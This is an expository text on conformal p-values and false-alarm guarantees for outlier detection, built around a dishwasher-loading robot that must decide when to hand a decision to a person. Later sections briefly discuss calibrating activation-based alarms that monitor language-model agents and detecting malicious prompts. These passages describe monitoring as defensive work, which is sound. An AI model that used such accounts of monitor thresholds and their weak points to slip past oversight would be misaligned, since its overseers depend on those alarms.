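# Conformal p-values and false-alarm guarantees for outlier detection

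## Novelty scores, false alarms and exchangeable data

Outlier detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation comes from the same source as a set of reference data, such as ordinary card payments, the tracks of ships on their usual routes, or recordings of a robot working properly. A conformal p-value helps make that decision and is based on where the new observation ranks among the reference observations by how unusual each one looks. If the data are exchangeable, the user can fix in advance how often an ordinary observation will set off an alarm.

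Such a tool can help decide when an artificial agent should stop and ask for help. Suppose a household robot has learned to load a dishwasher from a few hundred demonstrations. It can handle plates and mugs, but one evening a cat is asleep on the lower rack, and the robot should hand the decision to a person. For such cases, its engineers have attached a detector that gives each camera image a score, with higher scores for images that resemble the demonstrations less, and the image of the cat scores 7.3.

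A novelty score of 7.3 doesn't show by itself whether an observation is unusual. The score might be a distance inside a neural network, in units that mean nothing outside that network, and retraining the detector could change the scale. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe this situation as typical in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. They say that detectors are good at ranking observations from ordinary to strange, but that people then choose the cutoff by intuition or by looking at a plot, and cannot work out how often they will flag normal observations by mistake.

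### Inliers, outliers and the two kinds of mistake

A detector gives each observation a novelty score, and here a larger score always means more unusual. (Some papers use the opposite convention, including the one by Bates and colleagues discussed below.) An inlier is an observation from the same distribution as the reference data, and an outlier is an observation from anywhere else. Neither definition depends on whether the observation is dangerous. If the robot sometimes dropped a glass in the reference recordings, then a dropped glass is an inlier, while a harmless new tablecloth may well be an outlier.

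The detector's user cannot see where an observation came from, so the decision takes the form of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the dull explanation that the test tries to rule out, in this case that the new observation is an inlier. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the data, that rarely comes out small when the null hypothesis is true. Precisely, for every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1,

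$$P(p \le t) \le t \quad \text{when the null hypothesis is true.}$$

If a detector flags every observation whose p-value is at most $t = 0.05$, its false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging an inlier, is at most 5%. Conformal p-values provide this guarantee because they are based on ranks. A conformal p-value is essentially the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score.

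The other mistake is to miss an outlier. Power is the probability that the test flags an outlier when there is one, and the inequality above doesn't guarantee any minimum power. A detector that ignored the camera and drew its scores from a random number generator would satisfy the 5% limit but catch only about 5% of the outliers.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the observation has a 3% chance of being an inlier. Suppose the robot takes 1,000 images, of which 10 are outliers, and the detector catches 8 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will also flag about 50 of the 990 inliers, so about 50 of its 58 alarms are false even though it is working as specified. Limiting the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false, takes a further procedure. Shafer and Vovk (2007) point out in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that a 95% confidence level likewise describes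 the method before any data come in, when it would be safe to offer 19 to 1 odds on the result. After seeing the data, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless its unit is stated, such as a single reading or a whole run. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a monitor for sensor data with a level of 0.001 per reading. With a reading every ten seconds, that is roughly one false alarm every three hours, or eight or nine a day. For the robot, a 5% rate per step would mean two or three false alarms on average in a run of 50 ordinary steps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead limits the probability of raising any alarm during a whole successful run. A 5% limit per run is much stricter than a 5% rate per step.

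### Three sets of data

Before any testing starts, the user splits the reference data into a training set, used to build the detector, and a calibration set, used only to supply the scores against which new scores are ranked. The new observations make up the test set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) splits the reference data into equal halves, but only to keep the notation simple.

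New scores are ranked against the scores of calibration images because these images are as new to the detector as the image being tested. Ranking against training images could be unfair. Suppose a detector's score is the distance to the nearest training image. Every training image would score zero, so any new image, however ordinary, would score higher than all of them and raise an alarm. Most detectors are not this extreme, but any detector can fit its own training data more closely than fresh data of the same kind.

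### Exchangeable data

Fair, that is, provided that the new observation, if it is an inlier, could just as well have turned up anywhere among the calibration observations. Exchangeability is the exact form of this condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ as exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the positions,

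$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \ \text{has the same joint distribution as} \ (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Shafer and Vovk illustrate exchangeability with a bag of tiles. Someone observes a sequence of values, writes each one on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and gives the bag to a friend, who knows the joint distribution but did not see the order. If the variables are exchangeable, knowing the distribution does not help the friend reconstruct the order. For example, if the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, each of the 30 distinguishable orders has probability 1/30.

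In outlier detection, suppose there are 19 calibration scores and one new score, all different. If the 20 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is the largest is exactly 1 in 20.

The more familiar assumption in statistics is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the others. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but the reverse is not always true, as an example with coins shows.

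Shafer and Vovk give the example of two biased coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If you pick one at random, without knowing which, and toss it repeatedly, the tosses are not independent. A head on the first toss suggests that you have the coin that favors heads, so the chance of a second head rises from 50% to 82%. The tosses are still exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains.

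Now take a "sticky" sequence. The first result is a fair toss, and each later result repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Every single result, viewed alone, is still heads half the time, so the sequence is identically distributed. But the order matters, as the probabilities for two heads and a tail show:

| Sequence | Head, head, tail | Head, tail, head | Tail, head, head |
|---|---|---|---|
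| Fair coin, independent tosses | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One biased coin, picked at random | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Sticky sequence | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

In the sticky sequence, a tail in the middle takes two switches, while a tail at either end takes only one. (The example needs three tosses because if two tosses have the same chance of heads, "head, tail" and "tail, head" must be equally probable.) Data recorded over time, such as the successive steps of an agent's run, tend to look like the bottom row, which is why Hennhöfer and colleagues name serial dependence as a standard way for the assumption to fail.

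Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like the biased coin's flips, as if a distribution were first picked at random and the values were then drawn from it independently. Finite exchangeable sequences can also arise in a few other ways, such as dealing cards from a pack without putting them back.

In practice, the assumption tends to fail when the calibration tosses and the new toss come from different coins. Suppose the engineers record all of their calibration runs in one kitchen, chosen at random, and then send the robot to another, also chosen at random. Each run, taken on its own, comes from the same population of kitchens. But the calibration runs are exchangeable only with each other, not with the new run, because they all share a kitchen that the new run doesn't.

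An engineer who splits a set of recorded images at random can be sure that the two parts are exchangeable with each other, because drawing at random from a finite pool always produces an exchangeable sample. Shuffling doesn't extend this guarantee to tomorrow's image, which was never in the pool. Treating that image as exchangeable with the recorded ones is an assumption about the world, and the engineer needs a reason to believe it.

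### What "distribution-free" means

Papers on conformal methods usually describe them as distribution-free. An example from Shafer and Vovk's tutorial illustrates what this property provides. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn and counted how often ball number 1 came up in each hundred draws. Their first 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22, and the task is to predict the twentieth.

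R. A. Fisher published a rule for such problems in 1935. It assumes that the counts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and uses the average and spread of the 19 counts to calculate a 95% interval of 9.55 to 23.51 for the next count, which was 16. If only high counts matter, a one-sided version of the calculation puts the 5% cutoff at about 22.4.

Ranking gives nearly the same cutoff without assuming a bell curve. If the 20 counts are exchangeable, the chance that the last one exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20, so flagging anything above the largest of the first 19, which was 22, has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. For balls from an urn, the bell curve is a good approximation and the choice of method hardly matters. But there is usually no reason to expect a neural network's scores to follow a bell curve or any other textbook shape, and a cutoff that depends on one could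 be badly off.

"Distribution-free" means that the user does not have to know or model the distribution of the data. The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, and Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal guarantees hold at any sample size, whereas many statistical results hold only as the sample size grows to infinity. The data must still be exchangeable, and some stronger results require more than that. Bates and colleagues, for example, require independent data for their guarantees about one particular calibration set.

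Angelopoulos and colleagues treat ranking a new point as a case of the permutation test, which compares the data with reorderings of the same data. The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the whole list is exchangeable, so a small p-value is, strictly speaking, evidence against exchangeability. A cat on the rack could explain a small p-value, but so could a smear that has been building up on the lens since calibration.

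### Where the method came from

Conformal methods began as a way of attaching confidence to classifications. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) gave a new object each of two possible labels in turn and measured how badly it then fitted in with the labelled examples. The measurement used support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary in a support vector machine. They tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 7s in US postal data. It made 5 errors in 100, compared with 1 for the ordinary classifier, but it also gave a degree of confidence for each prediction.

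This included something close to an outlier test, though it was not one itself. The paper called the data "hardly possible" when neither label fitted, and reported that predictions in such cases were typically very poor.

Instead of p-values, the 1998 method used a "measure of impossibility", a nonnegative quantity averaging at most one. It was originally compared to the prize on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery, where a huge win is possible but should be rare. Statisticians now call such quantities e-values (Vovk, 2020, *Cross-conformal e-prediction*). P-values replaced them mainly because their guarantee is easy to state, as a probability of error no greater than a level chosen beforehand.

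Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman brought the idea to anomaly detection through their work on maritime surveillance. Their first paper on it was *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). Some later papers, including *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), date the method to Laxhammar's 2014 work, but *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011) already uses the name "conformal anomaly detector" and presents a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" as an advantage.

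Laxhammar and Falkman faced a problem similar to the robot's. Smuggling, hijacking and drunkenness at sea are rare, and analysts who have to watch every ship get tired and miss things. In *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), they have the user choose a threshold based on how many false alarms the analysts can tolerate. A higher threshold catches more anomalies but wastes more of the analysts' time. The detector also keeps adding new tracks to its reference data, so unconfirmed anomalies can corrupt the data it uses to represent normal traffic. Having people check every track would bring back the work the detector is meant to save, so as a compromise they check only the alarms.

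That version of the algorithm recomputed the score of every past example each time a new one arrived. A later "inductive" version, the one now in general use, avoids this recomputation by splitting the data once into training and calibration sets.

Bates and colleagues extended the analysis to many tests at once. A bank screening payments for fraud, for example, tests thousands of them against a single calibration set, and someone has to follow up every alarm. The p-values are then not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration scores, and an unlucky calibration set can distort all of them. Earlier work on conformal outlier detection had not studied how this dependence affects procedures that combine many p-values. The basic method is still being applied to new kinds of data, including agents built on large language models in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026),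 which gives the same bound on the probability of a false alarm.

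## Turning a novelty score into a p-value

The robot's detector gave the image of the cat a score of 7.3. The engineers can turn that score into a p-value just by counting, but they have to do the steps in the right order. The usual procedure, called the split method, goes as follows.

1. Train the detector on the training set and nothing else.
2. Freeze it. From now on the score is a fixed function, so a given image always gets the same score, whatever other images the detector has processed in the meantime.
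3. Score the $n$ calibration observations, which gives $S_1, \ldots, S_n$.
4. Score the new observation, which gives $S_{n+1}$, and count the calibration scores that are at least as large.
5. Add one to the count and divide by $n+1$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the engineers have 99 calibration images, one from each of 99 ordinary evenings in the same kitchen, and three of them score 7.3 or more. The cat's p-value is then (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. The robot stops and calls someone if the engineers chose a level of 5%, but carries on loading if they chose 1%.

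The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so their units don't matter. The engineers could multiply every score by ten, or apply any other transformation that preserves the order, and the p-value would still be 0.04.

Freezing is easy to get wrong. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold for five detectors in PyOD, a Python library for anomaly detection, because they have no fixed scoring function after training. COPOD and ECOD are among the five. A less visible mistake is to train two detectors and keep whichever looks better on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to explain why this breaks the guarantee for prediction. The detector was chosen partly based on the calibration data, so it may suit those data better than fresh data. This is a mild form of the problem with ranking against training images.

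This also works with an existing detector. Engineers with a detector already running in a thousand kitchens can collect a fresh set of normal images, score them, and start computing p-values without retraining it.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the new observation is an inlier, exchangeable with the calibration observations. The same frozen function scores all of them, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. The p-value is just this rank, counted from the top, divided by $n+1$. It therefore takes each of the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \ldots, 1$ with the same probability, and for any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1,

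$$P(p \le t) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With 99 calibration scores and a threshold of 5%, five of the 100 possible ranks lead to an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. With 50 calibration scores it is two ranks out of 51, or 3.9%.

When some scores are equal, a different argument gives the inequality. For a whole number $k$, call a score "high" if at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, itself included, are at least as large as it is. At most $k$ scores can be high, because every high score is at least as large as the lowest high score, and by definition at most $k$ scores are. The new score is no more likely to be high than any of the others, so its chance of being high is at most $k/(n+1)$. The new score is high exactly when its p-value is at most $k/(n+1)$.

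This proof uses exchangeability only to claim that the new score is no more likely to be high than any other. The other steps hold for any list of numbers. If the dishwasher has started to leak steam since calibration, the engineers can still count correctly, but ordinary images are now more likely to rank high, so the 5% false-alarm rate is wrong.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the detector's quality, so even the random-number detector from the previous section keeps to its 5%. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) makes the same point about prediction, saying that with a totally wrong score, the output will be useless but never misleading. That is a fair description of the error rate, but anyone who took the lack of an alarm from such a detector to mean that all was well in the kitchen would still be misled.

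The added one in the formula counts the new score itself, which is always at least as large as itself. Leaving it out raises the false-alarm rate substantially when $n$ is small. Suppose there are 20 calibration scores and the engineers use the share of them that are at least as large as the new one. At a 5% threshold, they would flag the new observation if that share were at most 1/20, which means the new score ranked first or second among 21. This happens to an inlier 2 times in 21, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. Whenever the new score ranked first, the supposed p-value would be zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that leaving out the one was common in permutation tests in the late 20th century, and that Phipson and Smyth showed in 2010 how badly this could inflate the error rate.

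### The smallest possible p-value

A conformal p-value computed from $n$ calibration points can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, however strange the new observation is. An alarm at level $\alpha$ is therefore possible only if $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, which means the calibration set must have size $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$.

| False-alarm level | Smallest calibration set that allows an alarm | With 999 calibration scores, how many may equal or exceed a flagged score |
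|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 99 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 |

With 98 calibration images and a level of 1%, the robot would never raise an alarm, no matter how unusual a new image was. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold because there would be no alarms.

Using the minimum number of calibration scores also makes the test sensitive to a single image. With exactly 19 calibration scores and a level of 5%, the new score has to exceed all 19, so one calibration image with an unusually high score can prevent the detection of every outlier that scores lower. With 99 scores and the same level, the robot will still stop if up to four calibration images score higher than the cat. The lower limit on the p-value is a more serious obstacle for someone who tests many observations at once, because the cutoffs are then much lower.

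One way to get p-values below the floor is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read the p-value off its tail. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer this as an option in their software. It can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that it is no longer a conformal method and has no guarantee at any finite sample size. There are no data past the largest calibration score, so the p-value there depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

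### Ties and random draws

Many detectors often give different inputs the same score. Suppose the robot's detector scores an image by counting the objects it cannot identify, and a new image contains two. Of the 99 calibration images, two contain more than two such objects and seven contain exactly two. The ordinary p-value counts all nine, so it is (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.10.

Counting every tie against an alarm is safe, but the false-alarm rate may fall well below the chosen level, and the detector will then miss outliers it could have caught. A result proved by Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that the rate falls short of the level by at most $1/(n+1)$ plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This gap is very small with a continuous score and a few hundred calibration points, but it could be most of a 5% level if the detector's score is a count of objects.

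The standard remedy is to break ties at random. Let $A$ be the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, $E$ the number equal to it, and $U$ a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The smoothed p-value is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{A + (E+1)\,U}{n+1}.$$

In the example, $A = 2$ and $E = 7$, so the smoothed p-value falls between 0.02 and 0.10 and is at most 0.05 with probability 3/8.

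For an inlier, the smoothed p-value is exactly uniform, meaning that it is at most $t$ with probability exactly $t$. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* used smoothing earlier for predictions made one after another, where it also makes the errors independent. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove uniformity for any pattern of ties. If we know the 100 pooled scores but not which one is new, the new score is one of the eight equal to two with probability 8/100, and in that case its p-value is spread evenly over an interval of length 8/100. Every other block of tied scores also has an interval whose length equals the probability that the new score is in that block. The intervals fit together end to end and cover everything from 0 to 1, so the p-value is uniform.

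The proof requires an independent random draw for each test, which can produce p-values that look wrong. Suppose two new images both score above every calibration image. The one with the higher score may draw the larger random number and so get the larger p-value. Sorting the draws and giving the smallest to the highest score would prevent this, but the draws would then no longer be independent.

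Deng and Fu show that this can invalidate even a single test. Their example has one calibration score, one inlier and one outlier. The calibration score and the inlier's score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outlier's score is always just above 0.5. For the inlier's p-value to be at most 0.025, its score has to exceed the calibration score and the draw it receives has to be at most 0.05. There are three ways for the inlier to exceed the calibration score:

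| Position of the inlier | Probability | Draw it receives | Chance that the draw is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the calibration score and the outlier, with the outlier also above the calibration score | 1/4 | The smaller of two | 9.75% |
| Above the calibration score but below the outlier | 1/8 | The larger of two | 0.25% |
| Above the calibration score, with the outlier below it | 1/8 | Its own | 5% |

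The inlier's p-value has a 3.09% chance of being at most 0.025, compared with exactly 2.5% if the draws were independent. When either image could get the smaller draw, the inlier gets it twice as often as the other image does.

The excess is small here, but it can be larger. Deng and Fu also simulated 1,000 tests, half of them on inliers, with 19 calibration scores and a standard procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate below 5%. The rate was about 2.5% with independent draws, but with sorted draws it was 31% in one setting and 36% in another.

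A second shortcut, for someone who has kept only the calibration scores and the ordinary p-values, is to spread each p-value over the gap between it and the next lower value that the calibration set allows. Without ties, this is the same as proper smoothing. With ties, it can fail, because a new score equal to a calibration score gets the same ordinary p-value as one just below it. In Deng and Fu's counterexample, an inlier's p-value is at most 0.75 with probability 76.3%, which exceeds the 75% allowed. An exactly uniform p-value already meets the guarantee with equality, so any adjustment that sometimes lowers it and never raises it will break the guarantee.

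### Why smoothing cannot replace calibration data

Smoothing also works without ties. $E$ is then 0, and the random draw fills the gap between one rank and the next. This removes the floor on the p-value, so even a robot with 50 calibration images can raise an alarm at a level of 1%.

Deng and Fu measured how much they get. In their simulation, inlier scores follow a bell curve and outlier scores follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. They compared the ordinary and smoothed p-values with those of an "oracle" that knows the inlier distribution exactly. These are the shares of outliers flagged at a level of 1%, with fresh calibration data each time:

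| Calibration scores | Ordinary p-value | Smoothed p-value | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| 500 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.9% |

With 50 calibration scores, smoothing recovers a good part of the lost power, but crudely. A score above all 50 gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/51, which is at or below 0.01 about half the time, whether the score is barely above the highest calibration score or far beyond it. The oracle distinguishes these two cases and flags the second. With 500 calibration scores, the ordinary p-value needs no randomization to do nearly as well as the oracle.

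The same limit shows up in the variance. Take a score that a fraction $q$ of all inliers would exceed, so that the oracle's p-value is $q$. If the calibration scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the smoothed p-value varies around roughly this value with variance

$$\frac{n\,q(1-q) + 1/12}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from random variation in the calibration sample, and the 1/12 comes from the random draw. For $n = 50$ and $q = 0.1$, these terms are 4.5 and 0.08, and the standard deviation of the p-value is about 0.04. An observation that should have a p-value of 0.10 could therefore easily get 0.06 or 0.14. Repeating the draw many times would average out the 0.08 but not the 4.5.

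Random draws also have the practical drawback that the same input can lead to different decisions. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) remarks that a patient would not want a diagnosis to change with a random seed. The robot's owner might likewise object if the robot stopped for a cat on Monday but not on Tuesday, when shown an identical image. For a single decision about whether to stop, the ordinary p-value is probably the better choice if the calibration set is large enough, since it loses little power and gives the same answer every time.

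### Refitting with the new observation included

The split method uses each reference observation for only one purpose. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) lists the drawbacks: the detector learns from less data, the p-values are coarser, and the result depends on the random split. A dishonest analyst could try several splits and report the one with the most convenient discoveries.

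The full method is older and does not split the data. It adds the new observation to the reference data, trains the detector on all $n+1$ observations, scores them all, and ranks the new score among them. The comparison is fair because the detector is trained on the new observation in the same way as on the others. This requires that training not depend on the order of the data. If the new observation always came last and the algorithm gave extra weight to the last example, the symmetry would break. The split method doesn't need this condition because its detector is fixed before the calibration data are used.

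Suppose the novelty score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. Section 1's detector failed when ranked against its own training images because each of them was at distance zero from itself. The full method avoids this by measuring the distance from each observation to the nearest *other* observation. If the reference readings are 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the new reading is 20, the distances are 1, 1, 2 and 4 for the reference readings and 11 for the new one. This gives $p = 1/5$, the smallest value possible with four reference readings. If they had been split into two training and two calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/3. The new reading can also change the reference readings' scores. If it were 10, the distance for 9 would drop from 4 to 1. All five distances would then be at least as large as the new reading's own distance of 1, so the p-value would be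 1.

This dependence makes the full method computationally demanding, because the engineers generally have to retrain the detector for every new observation. That is infeasible for a large neural network and a camera that takes an image every second. A flexible detector might also learn to treat the cat as ordinary, because the cat is in its training data. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the detector might lose power to detect outliers.

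Some scores make refitting unnecessary. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prove that with the nearest-neighbour distance, a single threshold computed in advance gives the same guarantee. They wanted to avoid setting data aside because they had so little, in some cases about 25 examples. Their examples are states that a person had judged unsafe, so their guarantee limits missed failures, not false alarms. Lee and colleagues use all the data for a similar reason, since labelled examples are expensive in one of their applications, detecting malicious prompts to language models. They train on the reference data and a whole batch of new prompts together, and measure the evidence with e-values.

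### What the p-value does not measure

The cat's p-value of 0.04, like the 0.03 in the previous section, is not the probability that the image is an inlier. That probability depends on how common outliers are and what scores they tend to get. The p-value can't contain information about either, because the engineers used no outliers to compute it.

The p-value also depends on the detector. A second detector, trained on the same data but more sensitive to colour than to shape, might give the same cat a p-value of 0.50. Both p-values would be valid, but the second detector would be worse at detecting cats as outliers.

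A smaller p-value does not mean greater danger. With 99 calibration images, any new image that scores above all of them gets a p-value of 0.01, whether it shows an unfamiliar casserole dish or a fire. Among images with lower scores, the order depends on what the detector is sensitive to. A detector that reacts strongly to patterns could well give a new tablecloth a smaller p-value than a thin trail of smoke.

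## The false-alarm rate with one particular calibration set

The 5% false-alarm rate in the previous section is an average over all the sets of 99 images that the engineers might have collected. A guarantee about such an average is called a marginal guarantee. The engineers collected only one set, though, and the robot will compare every new image with it for months.

Suppose the company puts robots in 1,000 kitchens and calibrates each one separately, on 99 images from ordinary evenings in that kitchen. The average false-alarm rate across kitchens will be very close to 5%, but the rate will be above 10% in about 25 kitchens and below 2% in about 50. A household in the first group gets at least twice as many false alarms as it expected, and the rate stays there until someone recalibrates the robot. Bates and colleagues describe the same problem for a company that has paid for one expensive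 set of clean data. The marginal guarantee covers the average over companies with different data sets, which may not satisfy an individual company.

### How the realised rate varies

The numbers for the 1,000 kitchens follow from an exact result that requires scores without ties and independent data. The marginal guarantee does not require independence.

At level $\alpha$, the robot raises an alarm when the new score is larger than the $l$-th largest calibration score, where $l$ is the integer part of $(n+1)\alpha$. With 99 calibration images and a level of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-largest calibration score. The realised false-alarm rate $R$ is the probability that a new inlier scores above this fixed threshold.

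For each calibration score $S_i$, let $U_i$ be the share of all inliers that would score higher. An inlier drawn at random has a 10% chance of being among the most unusual 10% of inliers, a 20% chance of being among the most unusual 20%, and so on, so each $U_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The $l$-th largest score has the $l$-th smallest $U_i$. The realised rate is therefore the $l$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers, and its distribution is a standard result:

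$$R \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l), \qquad E[R] = \frac{l}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{l\,(n+1-l)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1. Neither the detector nor the distribution of the images appears in the formula.

| At a level of 5% | 99 calibration scores | 1,000 calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the realised rate | Beta(5, 95) | Beta(50, 951) |
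| Mean | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance that the rate is above 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Rate that 1 calibration set in 20 exceeds | 9.0% | 6.2% |

Collecting ten times as much calibration data reduces how far the false-alarm rate goes above 5%, but not the chance that it does. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often someone gets a bad calibration set.

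The amount of calibration data needed depends on the level. In an illustration with 1,000 calibration points, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) judges the spread small enough for the average to represent what a user will get. That seems fair at a level of 5%, but Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is about the number of calibration scores at or beyond the threshold. With 1,000 scores, that number is 50 at a level of 5%, for a relative spread of 14%, but only 10 at a level of 1%, for a spread of 31%. At a level of 0.1%, a set of 999 scores is just large enough to allow an alarm, and the realised rate is more than double the level in 13.5% of calibration sets.

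Engineers can estimate the realised rate by testing the robot on fresh inliers, but the result also depends on which inliers happen to be drawn for the test. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed rate follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which combines the random variation from the calibration set and the test set. With 99 calibration images and 100 test images, the two sets contribute equally, and the observed rate has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. An observed rate of 8% is therefore no reason to think that the method has failed.

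A large enough gap between the target and observed false-alarm rates is evidence that the calibration and test data come from different distributions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited alarms based on the internal activations of language-model agents. One alarm's threshold was set at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores to keep false alarms below 10%, but the alarm went off in 14 of 75 safe test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. An unlucky calibration set was a poor explanation, so Gao concluded that the two distributions differed.

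### Certifying one threshold

The engineers can also use the Beta distribution to get a calibration-conditional guarantee, one that holds with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set they have. They set a stricter threshold at the $r$-th largest calibration score, choosing $r$ small enough that a Beta($r$, $n+1-r$) variable is below 5% with probability at least 95%.

With 99 images, the largest $r$ that works is 2, so the robot now stops only for an image that scores above the second-highest calibration image. Three calibration images scored at least as high as the cat, so the robot keeps loading. The average false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 2%, but the robot misses outliers it used to catch.

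With too few images even $r = 1$ fails. The threshold is then the highest calibration score, and the realised rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ calibration images belongs to the most unusual share $\alpha$ of inliers. This has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep it at or below $\delta$, the engineers need

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False-alarm level | Smallest set that allows an alarm | Smallest set that certifies a threshold with 95% confidence |
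|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Certifying the false-alarm rate for one particular calibration set with 95% confidence takes about three times as much data as guaranteeing it on average, because $\log(1/0.05)$ is about 3. One of the four settings in Gao's audit had only 23 independent calibration cases, too few to certify a threshold at either 5% or 10%, so its alarm could never go off.

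The minimum of 59 images is enough to set a threshold, but not a good one. With the highest score as the threshold, the average false-alarm rate is 1.7%, about a third of what the engineers would accept. Gao's largest setting had 372 calibration cases, so the threshold could be the twelfth-highest score, which gives an average rate of 3.2%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead starts from the confidence a user wants and computes the size of the calibration set from the inverse of the Beta distribution function.

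Ties between scores are harmless as long as the robot stops only for scores strictly above the threshold. They then tend to make the realised false-alarm rate lower than the Beta distribution predicts.

### Adjusting every p-value at once

A certificate of this kind covers one threshold, fixed in advance. Engineers who try several levels and keep the one they like best need more than that. So does anyone whose cutoff depends on the p-values themselves, as it does in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of the next section. Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values $p'$ that satisfy

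$$P\Big( P(p' \le t \mid \text{reference data}) \le t \ \text{ for all } t \Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

for inliers. The inner probability refers to a new inlier and the outer one to the draw of the calibration set. For at least 90% of calibration sets, say, the p-values are valid at every threshold simultaneously.

The construction replaces each ordinary p-value with a larger one:

1. Choose bounds $b_1 \le b_2 \le \ldots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers is at most $b_1$, the second smallest is at most $b_2$, and so on for all $n$ of them together.
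2. Compute the ordinary p-value, which has the form $i/(n+1)$.
3. Report $b_i$ instead. (A p-value of 1 stays at 1.)

For a given calibration set, a new inlier gets an ordinary p-value of at most $i/(n+1)$ exactly when it scores above the $i$-th largest calibration score. The probability of this is the $i$-th smallest of the uniform numbers $U_1, \ldots, U_n$. If the $i$-th smallest is at most $b_i$ for every $i$, then the adjusted p-value is at most $b_i$ with probability at most $b_i$, for every $i$.

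The bounds depend only on $n$ and $\delta$, so the engineers can compute them once and store them in a table. The adjustment makes the robot less likely to flag an image as unusual, but it never reverses the order of two images.

Many sequences of bounds would do, and Bates and colleagues compare four. The *Simes* version comes from a generalisation of an inequality used in multiple testing. With $k = n/2$,

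$$b_i = 1 - \delta^{1/k}\left(\prod_{r=0}^{i-2} \frac{n-k-r}{n-r}\right)^{1/k}.$$

For $i = 1$ the product is empty and equals 1. These bounds are tight for small p-values and useless for large ones, which is sensible when only small p-values lead to alarms.

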